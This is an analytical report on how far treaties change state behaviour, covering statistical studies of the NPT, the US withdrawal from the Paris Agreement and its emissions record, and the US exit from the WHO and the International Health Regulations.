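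The team converted these different outcomes to Z-statistics to put them on one scale. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. It measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, so a tiny effect in a huge set of trade figures can score higher than a large effect in a few countries. This could put security treaties at a disadvantage, because the events they aim to prevent are rare.

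Poirier and Hoffman advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. The review cannot support such a firm rule. The NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own, yet the most careful statistical study of it found that it had a large effect.

### How much did the NPT reduce the pursuit of nuclear weapons?

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, counted 13 earlier quantitative studies of whether the NPT is associated with less nuclear proliferation. Six found that it is, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

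Two of the earlier studies, as described in Potter (2010), *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, show the range of findings. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that parties to the treaty were only slightly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and concluded that the treaty also helps to spread nuclear technology, which offsets its restraining effect. Philipp Bleek found that signing made no difference to whether a state started a weapons programme, but that parties were less likely to finish one.

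These comparisons are vulnerable to selection because states with safe surroundings, or without the means to build a bomb, joined the NPT quickly, while those with more to give up tended to join late. To address this, Fuhrmann and Lupu used matching on data from 1970 to 2000, treating each country in each year as a separate observation. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, building on a method for measuring states' preferences that Lupu had outlined in *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* (2013). Then they paired observations of countries that had joined with observations of countries that had not but were similar on this and other measures.

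*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, by Daniel Bressler for the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that non-parties had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for parties.

Over ten years the difference looks even more striking. If every year carries the same chance, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of pursuing weapons at least once is:

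- Non-parties: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)^10, or about 50%
- Parties: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^10, or about 11%

But the years are not independent. Weapons programmes last for years, so a state that pursues weapons this year will probably do so next year, and one that has never shown any interest will probably stay out. If the same few states pursued weapons every year and the rest never did, the ten-year chances would be no higher than the yearly ones. The true figures lie somewhere between the yearly chances and the 50% and 11%, which are best read as upper limits. The large gap in the yearly chances does not depend on assuming that the years are independent.

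Bressler raises a more basic objection, that the NPT's effect may be fundamentally unidentified, meaning that no available data could separate it from countries' reasons for joining. He distinguishes three types of country that joined. Some never wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty changed nothing. Others wanted them but joined under pressure or for the benefits, and were then constrained. In the third type, one government joined and a later one regretted it but found the consequences of leaving too severe. All three look the same in the data, and countries that want weapons have good reason to pose as countries that do not.

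The data are also thin. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when the programmes started and ended. Few countries have built a bomb, so recoding one or two cases can change a result. Bressler still considers the 2016 study the most credible statistical answer so far. According to the study's own test, an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

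Case histories give weaker evidence that the treaty changed what states did. The political scientist Etel Solingen studied nine states and found that most of those that chose to stay non-nuclear, including Japan and South Korea, had decided before they ratified the NPT. Potter found that the treaty was only a secondary factor when Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. But some of the other factors may depend on the treaty. Kazakhstan's leaders listened when American officials told them that they could have a peaceful nuclear energy programme only if they gave up the weapons. The NPT is one reason for this condition.

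Some states that joined the treaty clearly had nuclear ambitions for it to restrain. Bressler's companion article for CSIS, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, lists Iraq, Libya, Iran, Syria and North Korea as parties that secretly worked towards weapons. Iraq may have been less than a year from a test in 1991. Membership therefore does not reliably prevent a programme, but Bressler argues that safeguards make cheating easier to detect and so riskier. He concludes that the NPT has probably limited proliferation, though by how much is difficult to say. That is a reasonable reading, because the matching study points to a real effect but the case histories give reason not to take its estimated size literally.

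### When a treaty also affects non-parties

Even if researchers solved the selection problem, comparing parties with non-parties could still give the wrong answer, because the treaty may also change how non-parties behave. If it does, their behavior does not show what would have happened without the treaty. Hoffman's team listed such spillovers among the biases to check for in each study.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. In each row, a researcher would see 6% of non-parties and 1% of parties pursuing weapons, a gap of 5 percentage points. The two groups in this example are otherwise alike, so selection explains none of the gap.

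| What the treaty does to non-parties | Pursuing weapons if there were no treaty | Gap the researcher sees | True reduction among parties | True effect on non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains them | 10% | 5 points | 9 points | 4 points lower |
| Nothing | 6% | 5 points | 5 points | None |
| Drives some to arm | 4% | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points higher |

In the first row, the comparison understates the treaty's effect on its parties and misses its effect on non-parties, so a treaty that restrained all states equally would appear to have no effect. In the last row, it overstates the treaty's benefit because part of the gap comes from non-parties behaving worse.

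Both kinds of spillover are plausible for the NPT. The treaty may hold a non-party back by restricting its supplies or by strengthening a general belief that respectable states do not build nuclear weapons. It may also push a state to build them, if that state resents a treaty that lets five countries keep their weapons or fears that its chance to arm is closing. Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to India's prime minister, gave the NPT's permanent extension in 1995 as one of the reasons for India's 1998 nuclear tests. But India had already tested a nuclear device in 1974, so the extension cannot have created its interest in the bomb.

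This problem is worst for the states this report is about, because an ordinary comparison uses non-parties as the baseline and so cannot measure how the treaty affected them. The comparison that CSIS describes as ideal would avoid this by comparing what each country did with the NPT in place to what it would have done if the treaty had never existed.

Old forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, whereas nine have them today. This difference is weak evidence that the NPT worked, because forecasts were already too pessimistic before the treaty existed. In 1957 US intelligence analysts expected Sweden to produce its first weapon in about 1961, but it had produced none by the time the NPT opened for signature in 1968. For other treaties, researchers have estimated what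 would have happened from a model or an earlier trend, as they did for the US exit from Paris and for WHO's tobacco treaty.

### Five questions to ask about any case

There are only a handful of cases, and no one can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, so the best approach is to collect several kinds of evidence about each state and see whether they agree.

1. What did the state want before it joined, refused or left? The most useful evidence is plans, budgets and internal arguments from before the decision, because a government has reasons to misrepresent its aims afterwards. If a state never wanted to do what the treaty forbids, its restraint is not evidence that the treaty works.

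2. What did it do afterwards? The comparison should be with the course the state was already on. If its conduct changed before it joined, the change may be selection, or it may be preparation for joining. If a new government took the state out, the policies that government would have adopted anyway need separating from those that the exit made possible.

3. What did similar states do? Good matches are scarcer than they seem. In the IMF data, states that signed had an average estimated chance of signing of 43%, compared with 2% for the pool of possible matches, so most of that pool was no use for comparison. A superpower has hardly any close matches at all.

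4. What did staying outside cost it? If the costs were trivial, the treaty probably did not cause any restraint the state showed. If they were heavy and the state carried on regardless, they give a rough minimum for how much its policy was worth to it.

5. Through which channel did the treaty reach it? A real influence should leave traces, such as a refused export licence, a condition attached to a loan or a minister's warning about sanctions. It also matters whether the same thing would have happened without the treaty. The United States can press an ally to abandon a weapons programme with or without the NPT, so that pressure counts as an effect of the treaty only to the extent that the treaty made it stronger or easier to apply.

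## The United States outside the Paris Agreement

American presidents have taken opposite positions on climate treaties, while the Senate's position has hardly changed. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN climate convention, which set no binding targets for cutting emissions. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any agreement that made rich countries cut emissions without similar commitments from developing ones. Five months later governments concluded an agreement of that kind, the Kyoto Protocol. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 (Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, 2023).

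Under the Paris Agreement, every state was expected to make a pledge but could write its own, which met the main American objections to Kyoto. In November 2014, after nine months of talks, Presidents Obama and Xi announced their countries' pledges together. The United States promised to cut its net emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. By the time the Paris conference opened a year later, 151 countries had announced pledges.

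### Joining and leaving without the Senate

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but presidents conclude most international agreements without that vote, and Obama accepted Paris on his own authority. His administration argued that the Senate had already approved the parent convention, and that existing laws let the government do what Paris required. It also relied on the emissions targets not being binding. Late in the conference, American negotiators noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts, which would have made the targets binding, and they would not accept it until it said "should".

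Many Republican senators replied that an agreement this important was a treaty, regardless of what the president called it, but the Senate never voted on it. In December 2020 Senator Ted Cruz urged Trump to submit the agreement to the Senate so that senators could reject it, which would have made it harder for Biden to rejoin without them, but Trump did not. Biden signed a new acceptance on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined 30 days later, after 107 days outside the agreement.

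Leaving the UN climate convention raises a harder legal question than leaving the Paris Agreement, because the Senate approved the convention. Trump announced the withdrawal in January 2026, and the one-year notice period began on 27 February. The Constitution doesn't specify who may end a treaty. Members of Congress sued President Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling the question, and presidents have continued to end treaties alone.

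Rejoining may not be so easy, because only parties to the convention can belong to Paris and a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Jean Galbraith argued in 2020 that the Senate's original approval of a treaty survives an exit, so a president can use it to rejoin. Other lawyers think an exit uses up the approval and that a president would need the support of 67 senators again. No court has decided the question. If a new Senate vote is required, one president can take the country out for much longer than his own term.

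### What the administration wanted

Trump's stated reasons have changed little. In 2017 he said Americans would lose jobs under Paris while China and India increased their emissions. In his 2025 order he complained that such agreements send taxpayers' money to countries that don't need or merit it. The administration still argues that the UN system puts unfair burdens on Americans, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

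These complaints don't apply well to the Paris Agreement, since the United States chose its own pledge and faced no penalty for missing it. But some officials saw a legal risk in staying. The agreement says a party may adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". According to press reports, White House lawyers worried in 2017 that this wording ruled out a weaker pledge, and that campaigners would cite it in lawsuits against the repeal of climate rules. Lawyers who had negotiated the text disagreed. The White House lawyers' worry is some evidence that membership constrained the government, though only through its own courts.

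### Emissions in and out of the agreement

| Period | US status | Yearly change in US emissions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 to November 2020 | Party; announced its exit in June 2017 | About +3% in 2018, −2% in 2019 and −10% in 2020 |
| November 2020 to February 2021 | Former party | Too short to measure |
| February 2021 to January 2026 | Party; gave notice again in January 2025 | +6.3% in 2021, +1.2% in 2022, −3.5% in 2023, −0.5% in 2024, +2.4% in 2025 |
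| Since 27 January 2026 | Former party | −1.3% in 2026 (projection, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels only) |

The 2021 to 2025 figures come from Rhodium Group's *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (2026). The 2026 projection comes from the Global Carbon Project, as reported in News' *Iran war disruption expected to curb global fossil fuel emissions, scientists say* (2026). Earlier figures are rounded from official inventories.

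Membership of the Paris Agreement explains almost none of the changes in US emissions shown in the table. Emissions rose in three of the five years of the second membership and look set to fall in the first year outside. The sharpest fall came in 2020, while the United States was withdrawing, but the pandemic caused it. Most of the rise in 2021 came from the recovery, when the economy grew by 6.1%. In 2026 the conflict with Iran has disrupted energy markets everywhere, and the Global Carbon Project expects similar falls among parties to the agreement, of 1.5% in the EU and 0.9% in China.

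The rise in 2025 also has ordinary causes. A cold winter pushed up emissions from buildings by 6.8%. Demand for electricity grew, partly because of data centres, just as gas became more expensive, so power companies burned more coal. Trump's policy changes were not a significant cause, according to AP's *US Carbon Pollution Rose in 2025* (2026). They may have contributed a little, because the administration has ordered some coal plants to stay open longer than planned.

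Prices explain much of the longer decline in emissions, to 18% below 2005 levels by 2025. Since about 2010, gas and renewables have displaced coal in power stations. Obama's main climate rule, the Clean Power Plan, aimed to cut power-sector emissions to 32% below 2005 levels by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and Trump repealed it in 2019, but the sector reached that level in about 2019 anyway.

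State policy has helped too. By March 2026, 33 states had laws setting standards for renewable or clean electricity, and 15 of them aimed for 100% clean power, according to *USA*, an assessment by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' climate policies. The effect of these laws is hard to separate from that of falling prices, since both favour the same wind and solar farms. America Is All In, a coalition that supports the Paris goals, concluded in October 2025 that states and cities could still cut emissions significantly by 2035, according to Center for Global Sustainability's *Despite Recent Policy Changes, Report Finds Action by State and Local Governments* (2025). However, Trump has told the Justice Department to identify and challenge state climate laws.

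### The exit or the repeals?

Trump's second exit came with the largest rollback of climate policy that Climate Action Tracker has analysed. In July 2025 he signed a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that ended most of the clean-energy tax credits Congress had passed or expanded in 2022. On 12 February 2026 he revoked the 2009 endangerment finding, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that greenhouse gases threaten human health. That finding legally required the government to regulate them, as Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) explain in *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* Without it, the EPA repealed its emissions standards for new vehicles. In September it repealed the 2024 standards for power plants and proposed to scrap the rest.

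Little of this shows up in emissions yet, and the repeal of the tax credits has for now sped up wind and solar construction. Projects that started construction before July 2026 can still claim the credits if they are running by the end of 2030, so developers have hurried to build, adding a record 40 gigawatts in 2025. Climate Action Tracker expects about 28 gigawatts a year until 2030 and then only 15 gigawatts a year until 2035, compared with the nearly 70 that forecasters expected before the law passed.

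The group projects that US emissions will be 14–15% higher in 2030, and 13–18% higher in 2035, than it expected under Biden's policies. Rhodium made a similar revision in September 2025, according to Semafor, lowering the fall in emissions it expected by 2035 from 38–56% to 26–35%. Both comparisons also reflect faster growth in electricity demand, so the repeals account for only part of the difference.

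None of these repeals required the United States to leave Paris. Trump signed the budget law and the EPA proposed revoking the endangerment finding six months before the exit took effect. As a party, the United States was still obliged to pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting its pledge. It was plainly doing the reverse, but no other government could stop it. Trump also repealed climate rules during his first term while the country was a party.

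Canada and New Zealand are still parties to the agreement, but Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) lists them alongside the United States as countries that are rolling back climate action. Under current policies, probably only six members of the G20 group of major economies will meet their unconditional pledges for 2030, according to the latest UN Environment Programme (UNEP) findings, reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

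The domestic repeals, rather than the exit from the Paris Agreement, will probably account for nearly all of the change in American emissions. The same government wanted both. If it had stayed in the agreement, it might have faced a few more lawsuits and some embarrassment at meetings, but neither seems likely to have saved the tax credits.

### What stopped at once

The decision to leave the Paris Agreement had a quicker effect on things the United States did only because it belonged to the climate treaties.

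The United States dropped its emissions pledges first. Biden had filed a new one in December 2024, a month before he left office, promising to cut emissions to 61–66% below 2005 levels by 2035. Climate Action Tracker now lists that pledge as void, along with the 2030 pledge and the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050.

The US government did not submit the emissions inventory due under the UN climate convention in April 2025, and the EPA has published none since Trump returned to office. Climate Action Tracker has switched to an inventory compiled at the University of Maryland. In September 2025 the EPA also proposed to end the programme under which factories and power plants report their emissions, which would deprive outside researchers of one of the best sources for compiling a substitute inventory.

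Trump's order of January 2025 cancelled the government's international climate finance plan, and that year the administration also withdrew about $4 billion that earlier administrations had promised to the UN's Green Climate Fund. The United States stayed away from the UN's annual climate conferences, COP30 in 2025 and COP31 in 2026, although it was entitled to attend both. It also asked UNEP to remove American data from its 2025 report on emissions. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called this "obviously impossible", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

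Almost all of this happened in 2025, while the United States was still legally a party. But after Trump announced the first exit in 2017, American officials kept attending the conferences, helped write the detailed rules for Paris and submitted inventories on time. The country's legal status was the same in both periods, so the difference must come from what the government wanted and how far officials could continue their work as before.

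### What leaving cost, and what still reaches the United States

The Paris Agreement puts very little pressure on a former party, judging by what a state loses by staying outside. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. The United States loses its vote in meetings of the parties and the chance to trade emissions credits with them under the agreement. Carbon border charges could cost its exporters more, but they depend on the carbon emitted in making the goods, and the EU's charge applies to parties as well.

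Legal pressure on the United States is no stronger for now. The International Court of Justice takes the view that non-parties have climate duties under customary law. This gives campaigners an argument, but the US government rejects it.

The Paris Agreement may have influenced American emissions more effectively through the price of solar panels. Since 2015, renewable power capacity worldwide has grown three times faster than UNEP's scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times faster. That growth has made panels cheaper everywhere, including in the United States. It is unclear how much of the growth the agreement caused, since Chinese industrial policy would have driven much of it anyway. But the agreement's influence on American emissions through panel prices continues after the US withdrawal.

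### Three estimates of the effect on other countries

Economists and political scientists tried to estimate how an American exit would affect the global effort before its effects could be observed. Their estimates differ mostly because they assume different reactions from other governments.

*The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement* (Larch and Wanner, 2022) assumes that other governments do not react to a withdrawal. It converts every pledge into a cut below "business as usual", the emissions expected in 2030 without climate policy. The pledged cuts come to 47% for the United States and 25.4% for the world. The US pledge makes up 31.8% of the planned world cut, so that share disappears if the United States drops its pledge.

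They then used a model of world trade to estimate leakage, which works like this:

1. The remaining parties tax carbon to meet their pledges, so they buy less coal, oil and gas.
2. World fuel prices fall.
3. The United States, with no target to meet, uses more of the cheaper fuel and ends up emitting more than it would have if nobody had a climate policy.
4. Some energy-intensive production also moves there, because it has no carbon tax.

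Leakage removes another 6.4% of the global emissions cut, mostly through fuel prices, for a total loss of just over 38%. If China left instead, the direct loss would be only 11.9%, because its pledge is mild. Leakage would remove another 12.2%.

These estimates are for a country that abandons climate policy altogether, which isn't the same as leaving a treaty. They also assume that the United States would otherwise have met its pledge. Climate Action Tracker's figures imply that Biden's policies would have brought emissions to roughly a third below 2005 levels in 2030, well short of the 50–52% cut he had promised. The two figures treat forests differently, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. The direct loss also depends on the baseline. On Houser and colleagues' figures, the first American pledge made up only about 20% of all the cuts countries pledged for 2030.

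Houser and colleagues asked whether American pledges encourage pledges from others. They needed a forecast that no pledge had yet influenced, so they used one that the International Energy Agency published on 12 November 2014, the day Obama and Xi announced their pledges. They measured each country's pledge as the gap between its forecast emissions for 2030 and the emissions it promised. This avoided relying on the baselines that some governments wrote into their pledges, several of which were inflated. They could quantify the pledges of 77 countries, 57 of which promised emissions below the forecast.

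The United States had pledged to cut 1,350 million tonnes and the other countries 5,256 million, or 3.9 tonnes for each American tonne. Houser and colleagues call this the climate reciprocity ratio. It was 2.5 to 3.0 for the updated pledges of 2020 and 2021, and 7.0 to 10.8 for the net-zero targets.

The ratio divides one set of pledges by another, so despite its name it does not measure American influence. It would be the same if every other government had ignored Washington. If the United States had pledged half as much and everyone else the same, the ratio would have doubled to 7.8, making American influence look greater. The paper concedes that its estimates are not causal. Its better evidence is the timing of pledges. The joint announcement with China came before most other pledges, and Japan and Canada announced stronger ones on the same day as Biden in 2021. But China announced its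 net-zero target and the EU strengthened its 2030 target in late 2020, while the United States was leaving.

Håkon Sælen and three colleagues modelled other countries' reactions in *How US Withdrawal Might Influence Cooperation Under the Paris Climate Agreement* (2020). They used an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which each country follows its own rules. In each round, countries make pledges, see how far others keep theirs, and adjust. The damage from an American exit depended heavily on how strongly countries reciprocated. At first the exit mainly affected American emissions, but over time it did more harm through other countries' emissions, as they lowered their pledges in response to others' shortfalls. Even a temporary exit significantly narrowed the conditions under which the world could stay below 2°C.

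### What other governments did in 2025 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2025 that the United States was the only country to have joined the Paris Agreement and then left. The widespread departures that some feared have not happened. Other countries have also not dropped pledges on anything like the scale expected if the ratio of 3.9 measured a real response that also worked in reverse, which would be more than five billion tonnes. By October 2026, every G20 member except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States had filed an emissions target for 2035.

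The pledges are late and weak, though. Only 60 of the 193 parties had submitted or announced one by the end of September 2025, according to Health Policy Watch. Mexico is the only G20 country whose latest plan strengthened its target for 2030. According to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions will fall to 11–15% below 2025 levels by 2035 if governments fully carry out the new pledges, but returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100 would take a 45% cut.

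That weakness began before the latest US withdrawal. Climate Action Tracker finds that global climate action has stalled for five years, most of them while Biden was president and the United States was a party. The UN climate secretariat reported "stagnation" in the ambition of pledges in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. The withdrawal could still be causing a slow loss of ambition of the kind Sælen and colleagues simulated. That effect would take another round or two of pledges to show, and even then nobody could observe what governments would have pledged if the United States had stayed.

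The best-known estimate is that the US exit adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100. UNEP's lead author, Anne Olhoff, gave that figure in October 2026, as reported in Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026). It is based on data from Climate Action Tracker, which put the effect of removing the American targets at 0.06–0.07°C, so the two estimates are not independent.

That figure mostly measures a change on paper. With the American pledge gone, the warming UNEP projects if countries keep their pledges rose to 2.6°C, while its projection under current policies stayed at 2.8°C. The removal also narrowed the gap between what countries promise and what they are on course to do, because a pledge that the United States was not keeping no longer counted. Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks the true effect is larger than UNEP's estimate,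 because other countries will reduce their efforts if the largest historical emitter does little.

The talks have suffered more visibly. COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall agreement, the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009, according to *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* (Vasilopoulos). The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, while Russia and a group of Arab states led by Saudi Arabia had opposed any explicit reference to phasing them out. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) puts most of the blame on the EU.

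The American absence may have made a deal harder, since the United States had helped to broker earlier ones and its money would have eased the quarrel over climate finance. But the Copenhagen talks failed even though Obama attended. At COP30, which the United States also missed, countries agreed to triple funding for climate adaptation by 2035. Countries in Antalya still settled 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that about 80 countries also signed a pledge to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

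The United States may do more damage by pressuring other countries than by being outside the agreement. The administration has threatened tariffs to get trading partners to buy more American gas, according to Climate Action Tracker, and it has tried to deter other governments from signing new climate agreements, especially a planned levy on shipping emissions. It was already doing this in 2025, before the exit took effect.

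## The United States outside the World Health Organization

The delegates who wrote WHO's constitution in 1946 deliberately left out a withdrawal clause because they thought the fight against disease needed every country. *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (Bosi, 2026) explains that they allowed for withdrawal only if the constitution was amended in a way a member could not accept. When the Soviet Union and six of its allies announced their withdrawal in 1949 and 1950, WHO refused to recognise it and called them "inactive members". All seven had returned by 1956 after paying a token part of the dues they had missed, and none had to join again.

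Unlike other members, the United States reserved a right to leave the WHO when it joined in 1948. Trump first used this right in July 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. The House of Representatives passed a spending package that would have barred the government from using the money to withdraw (Salaam-Blyther, Blanchfield and Weed, Congressional Research Service, 2020), but it never became law. The exit would have taken effect on 6 July 2021, but Biden cancelled it on his first day in office.

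Trump gave notice again on 22 January 2025, and this time nobody cancelled it. His reasons were much the same as in 2020. He said WHO had mishandled the pandemic, given in to political pressure from China and charged the United States too much.

### Did the United States have to pay first?

According to Fletcher's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (2026), the United States owed $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025, or $260.6 million in all. The Biden administration had not paid the 2024 dues, but the United States often pays UN agencies late. WHO bills its larger contributors half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, and the $280 million figure converts the francs at a later exchange rate. Galbraith and Helfer write in Just Security that the debt was "at least $133 million", probably because they counted only the dollar half.

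The State Department denies that the 1948 resolution makes payment a condition of leaving, according to *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo. The resolution says the United States may leave on one year's notice, "provided, however," that it meets its obligations for the "current fiscal year" in full. One could read this as a promise to pay eventually, in which case the United States would be outside WHO but still owe it money.

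The other reading, that payment is a condition of withdrawal, is stronger because "provided, however" normally introduces a condition. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also told a hearing in July 1947 that a withdrawing United States would have to pay for the current year to avoid abruptly upsetting WHO's finances. Nobody defined "current fiscal year", which could mean the year of the notice or the year of the exit, but the United States has not met the condition in either case because it has not paid its dues for either year.

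WHO's members have avoided ruling on whether the United States has left. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, put the question to the Executive Board in January 2026, but the Board made no recommendation. In May the World Health Assembly treated the United States as a member in arrears. Losing its vote is a weak penalty for a government that says it has already left, and WHO has no way to collect the debt. Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor at Georgetown University, told Reuters that the exit clearly broke US law but that Trump was "highly likely to get away with it".

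The dispute may matter more to a future president who wants to return. If the United States never legally left, it would not need a new vote in Congress to come back. It could probably do so as the Soviet bloc did, by agreeing to pay part of what it owes.

### Regulations that bind states unless they object

WHO's constitution also gives the Assembly an unusual power to make law. Regulations it adopts on the spread of disease bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, so a government that does nothing is bound.

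The main example is the International Health Regulations, whose current version dates from 2005, after the SARS outbreak. Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak could become an international emergency, and must avoid restricting travel and trade more than the risk justifies. The regulations contain no penalties.

In 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations to create a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and to commit governments to fairer access to vaccines and medicines. The United States had been among the first to propose revising the regulations, and the Biden administration endorsed the result, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). The Trump administration rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, saying they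 would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Experts called that claim "entirely untrue" in FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025). Italy also rejected the amendments, which took effect for most other countries that September.

HHS warned in its press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would become binding unless the United States rejected them, "regardless of the United States' withdrawal from the WHO". The government objected even though it was already leaving, which suggests that it did not regard the legal duty as meaningless. But objecting took only a letter, so this rule mostly binds governments that are not paying attention or do not mind.

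Rejecting the amendments left the 2005 regulations in place. The administration now says that they no longer bind the United States, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). If the United States is still a WHO member, this is wrong, because members can reject regulations only when they are new. If it has left, its duties may have ended with its membership, since they came through WHO's constitution. But a state can be a party to the regulations without belonging to WHO, as Liechtenstein is, and such a state must give six months' notice before leaving them. That provision was not drafted with former members in mind, and no court or WHO body has decided whether it applies to them.

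### How much the regulations constrained members during COVID-19

Leaving the regulations matters less if they did little to constrain members. On 30 January 2020 WHO declared an international emergency and advised against restricting travel. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Dozens of other countries also restricted travel.

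The regulations allow a state to go further than WHO advises, but it must have scientific grounds, and it must report any measure that significantly disrupts travel, with its reasons, within 48 hours. A group of lawyers led by Roojin Habibi argued in *The Lancet* that February that many of the restrictions broke these rules, and that at least two-thirds of the countries imposing them had not reported them to WHO. By 20 April every destination that the UN's tourism agency tracked had restrictions in place. WHO's advice did not stop governments from restricting travel. Some of the restrictions may have slowed the virus, in which case the advice was poor.

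Reporting was also slow. WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, when its staff found a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for details the next day and got them on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but the sequence became public only on 11 January, when a scientist in Shanghai released it without official permission.

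South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, as the regulations require. Within days, the United States, Britain and the EU restricted travel from southern Africa. Restrictions like these give the next government that detects an outbreak a reason to delay reporting it.

WHO cannot easily check whether countries are prepared, either. Each government grades its own preparedness every year, and researchers routinely question the results, as Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025) note in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*. Outside evaluations are voluntary. The regulations probably work better in ordinary outbreaks, when a government loses little by reporting. In the worst recent emergency, they constrained members so little that a non-party would have had little more freedom.

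### What the United States lost and kept

Outbreak warnings and influenza data are the main benefits at risk. WHO runs a network of laboratories that share flu viruses, and twice a year it recommends which strains vaccines should target. The United States has officially stopped taking part in WHO's technical groups. But American government scientists joined the flu consultation in 2025, after Trump gave notice of withdrawal, and in January 2026 a senior health official said limited participation might continue, Fletcher reports. WHO publishes its recommendations, so American vaccine makers can still follow them. The United States mainly risks losing early access to the data and a say in the decisions.

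The administration wants to replace the warnings with agreements with individual countries. By January 2026 it had signed about 15 health deals, mostly in Africa, worth an estimated $16 billion. The Independent reported that Gostin doubts the United States can get data-sharing agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries, and that he thinks China is particularly unlikely to sign one. Many new viruses first appear in China. But WHO membership did not get the United States prompt information from China in 2020, so the United States may be losing less information from there than it seems.

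Some US states want their own partnerships with WHO, according to KFF. The United States still belongs to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas. PAHO has a separate constitution, so a country can leave WHO and stay in PAHO, as Argentina says it is also doing.

Membership has not made the United States pay, however. *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reports that the country is responsible for half of PAHO's dues and owes nearly $135 million, and that the president's 2027 budget request would end the funding altogether. Congress may still restore the money, but for now the administration is treating PAHO much like the WHO, which it says it has left. PAHO has cut its budget by 17% and expects to go from 1,042 posts to about 869.

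### Who paid for the exit

American money was concentrated in a few of WHO's programmes. In 2024 and 2025 it paid for 34% of WHO's emergency work, about half of its tuberculosis work and 75% of its work on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. In response to the loss of this money, WHO cut about $1.1 billion over two years and about 2,400 staff.

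Most of this could have happened without the United States leaving. Voluntary contributions made up roughly five-sixths of what it usually gave, and a member may stop those at any time. The first Trump administration suspended funding in 2020, while the country was still a member. In 2025 the second Trump administration stopped paying both dues and voluntary contributions, a year before the exit took effect. Germany and Britain also cut their global health spending. As with American climate policy, the damage came mainly from the government's own preferences, and treaty membership did little to prevent it.

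China has filled only a small part of the gap. Its dues rose by 57% to $138 million, making it the largest payer of dues, but it ranks tenth in voluntary contributions, according to the South Korean newspaper Kookmin Ilbo. The 57% combines two increases. WHO's members had already agreed to raise everyone's dues by 20%, and China's share of the total rose from about 15% to 20% because the UN recalculated what each country can afford. Neither increase was a response to the American exit.

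In May 2025 China also promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. The United States used to give $570 million a year voluntarily. In October 2026 the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported that nobody had been able to trace any payment from China's pledge. Taiwanese media are often hostile to Beijing, and the money may just be late.

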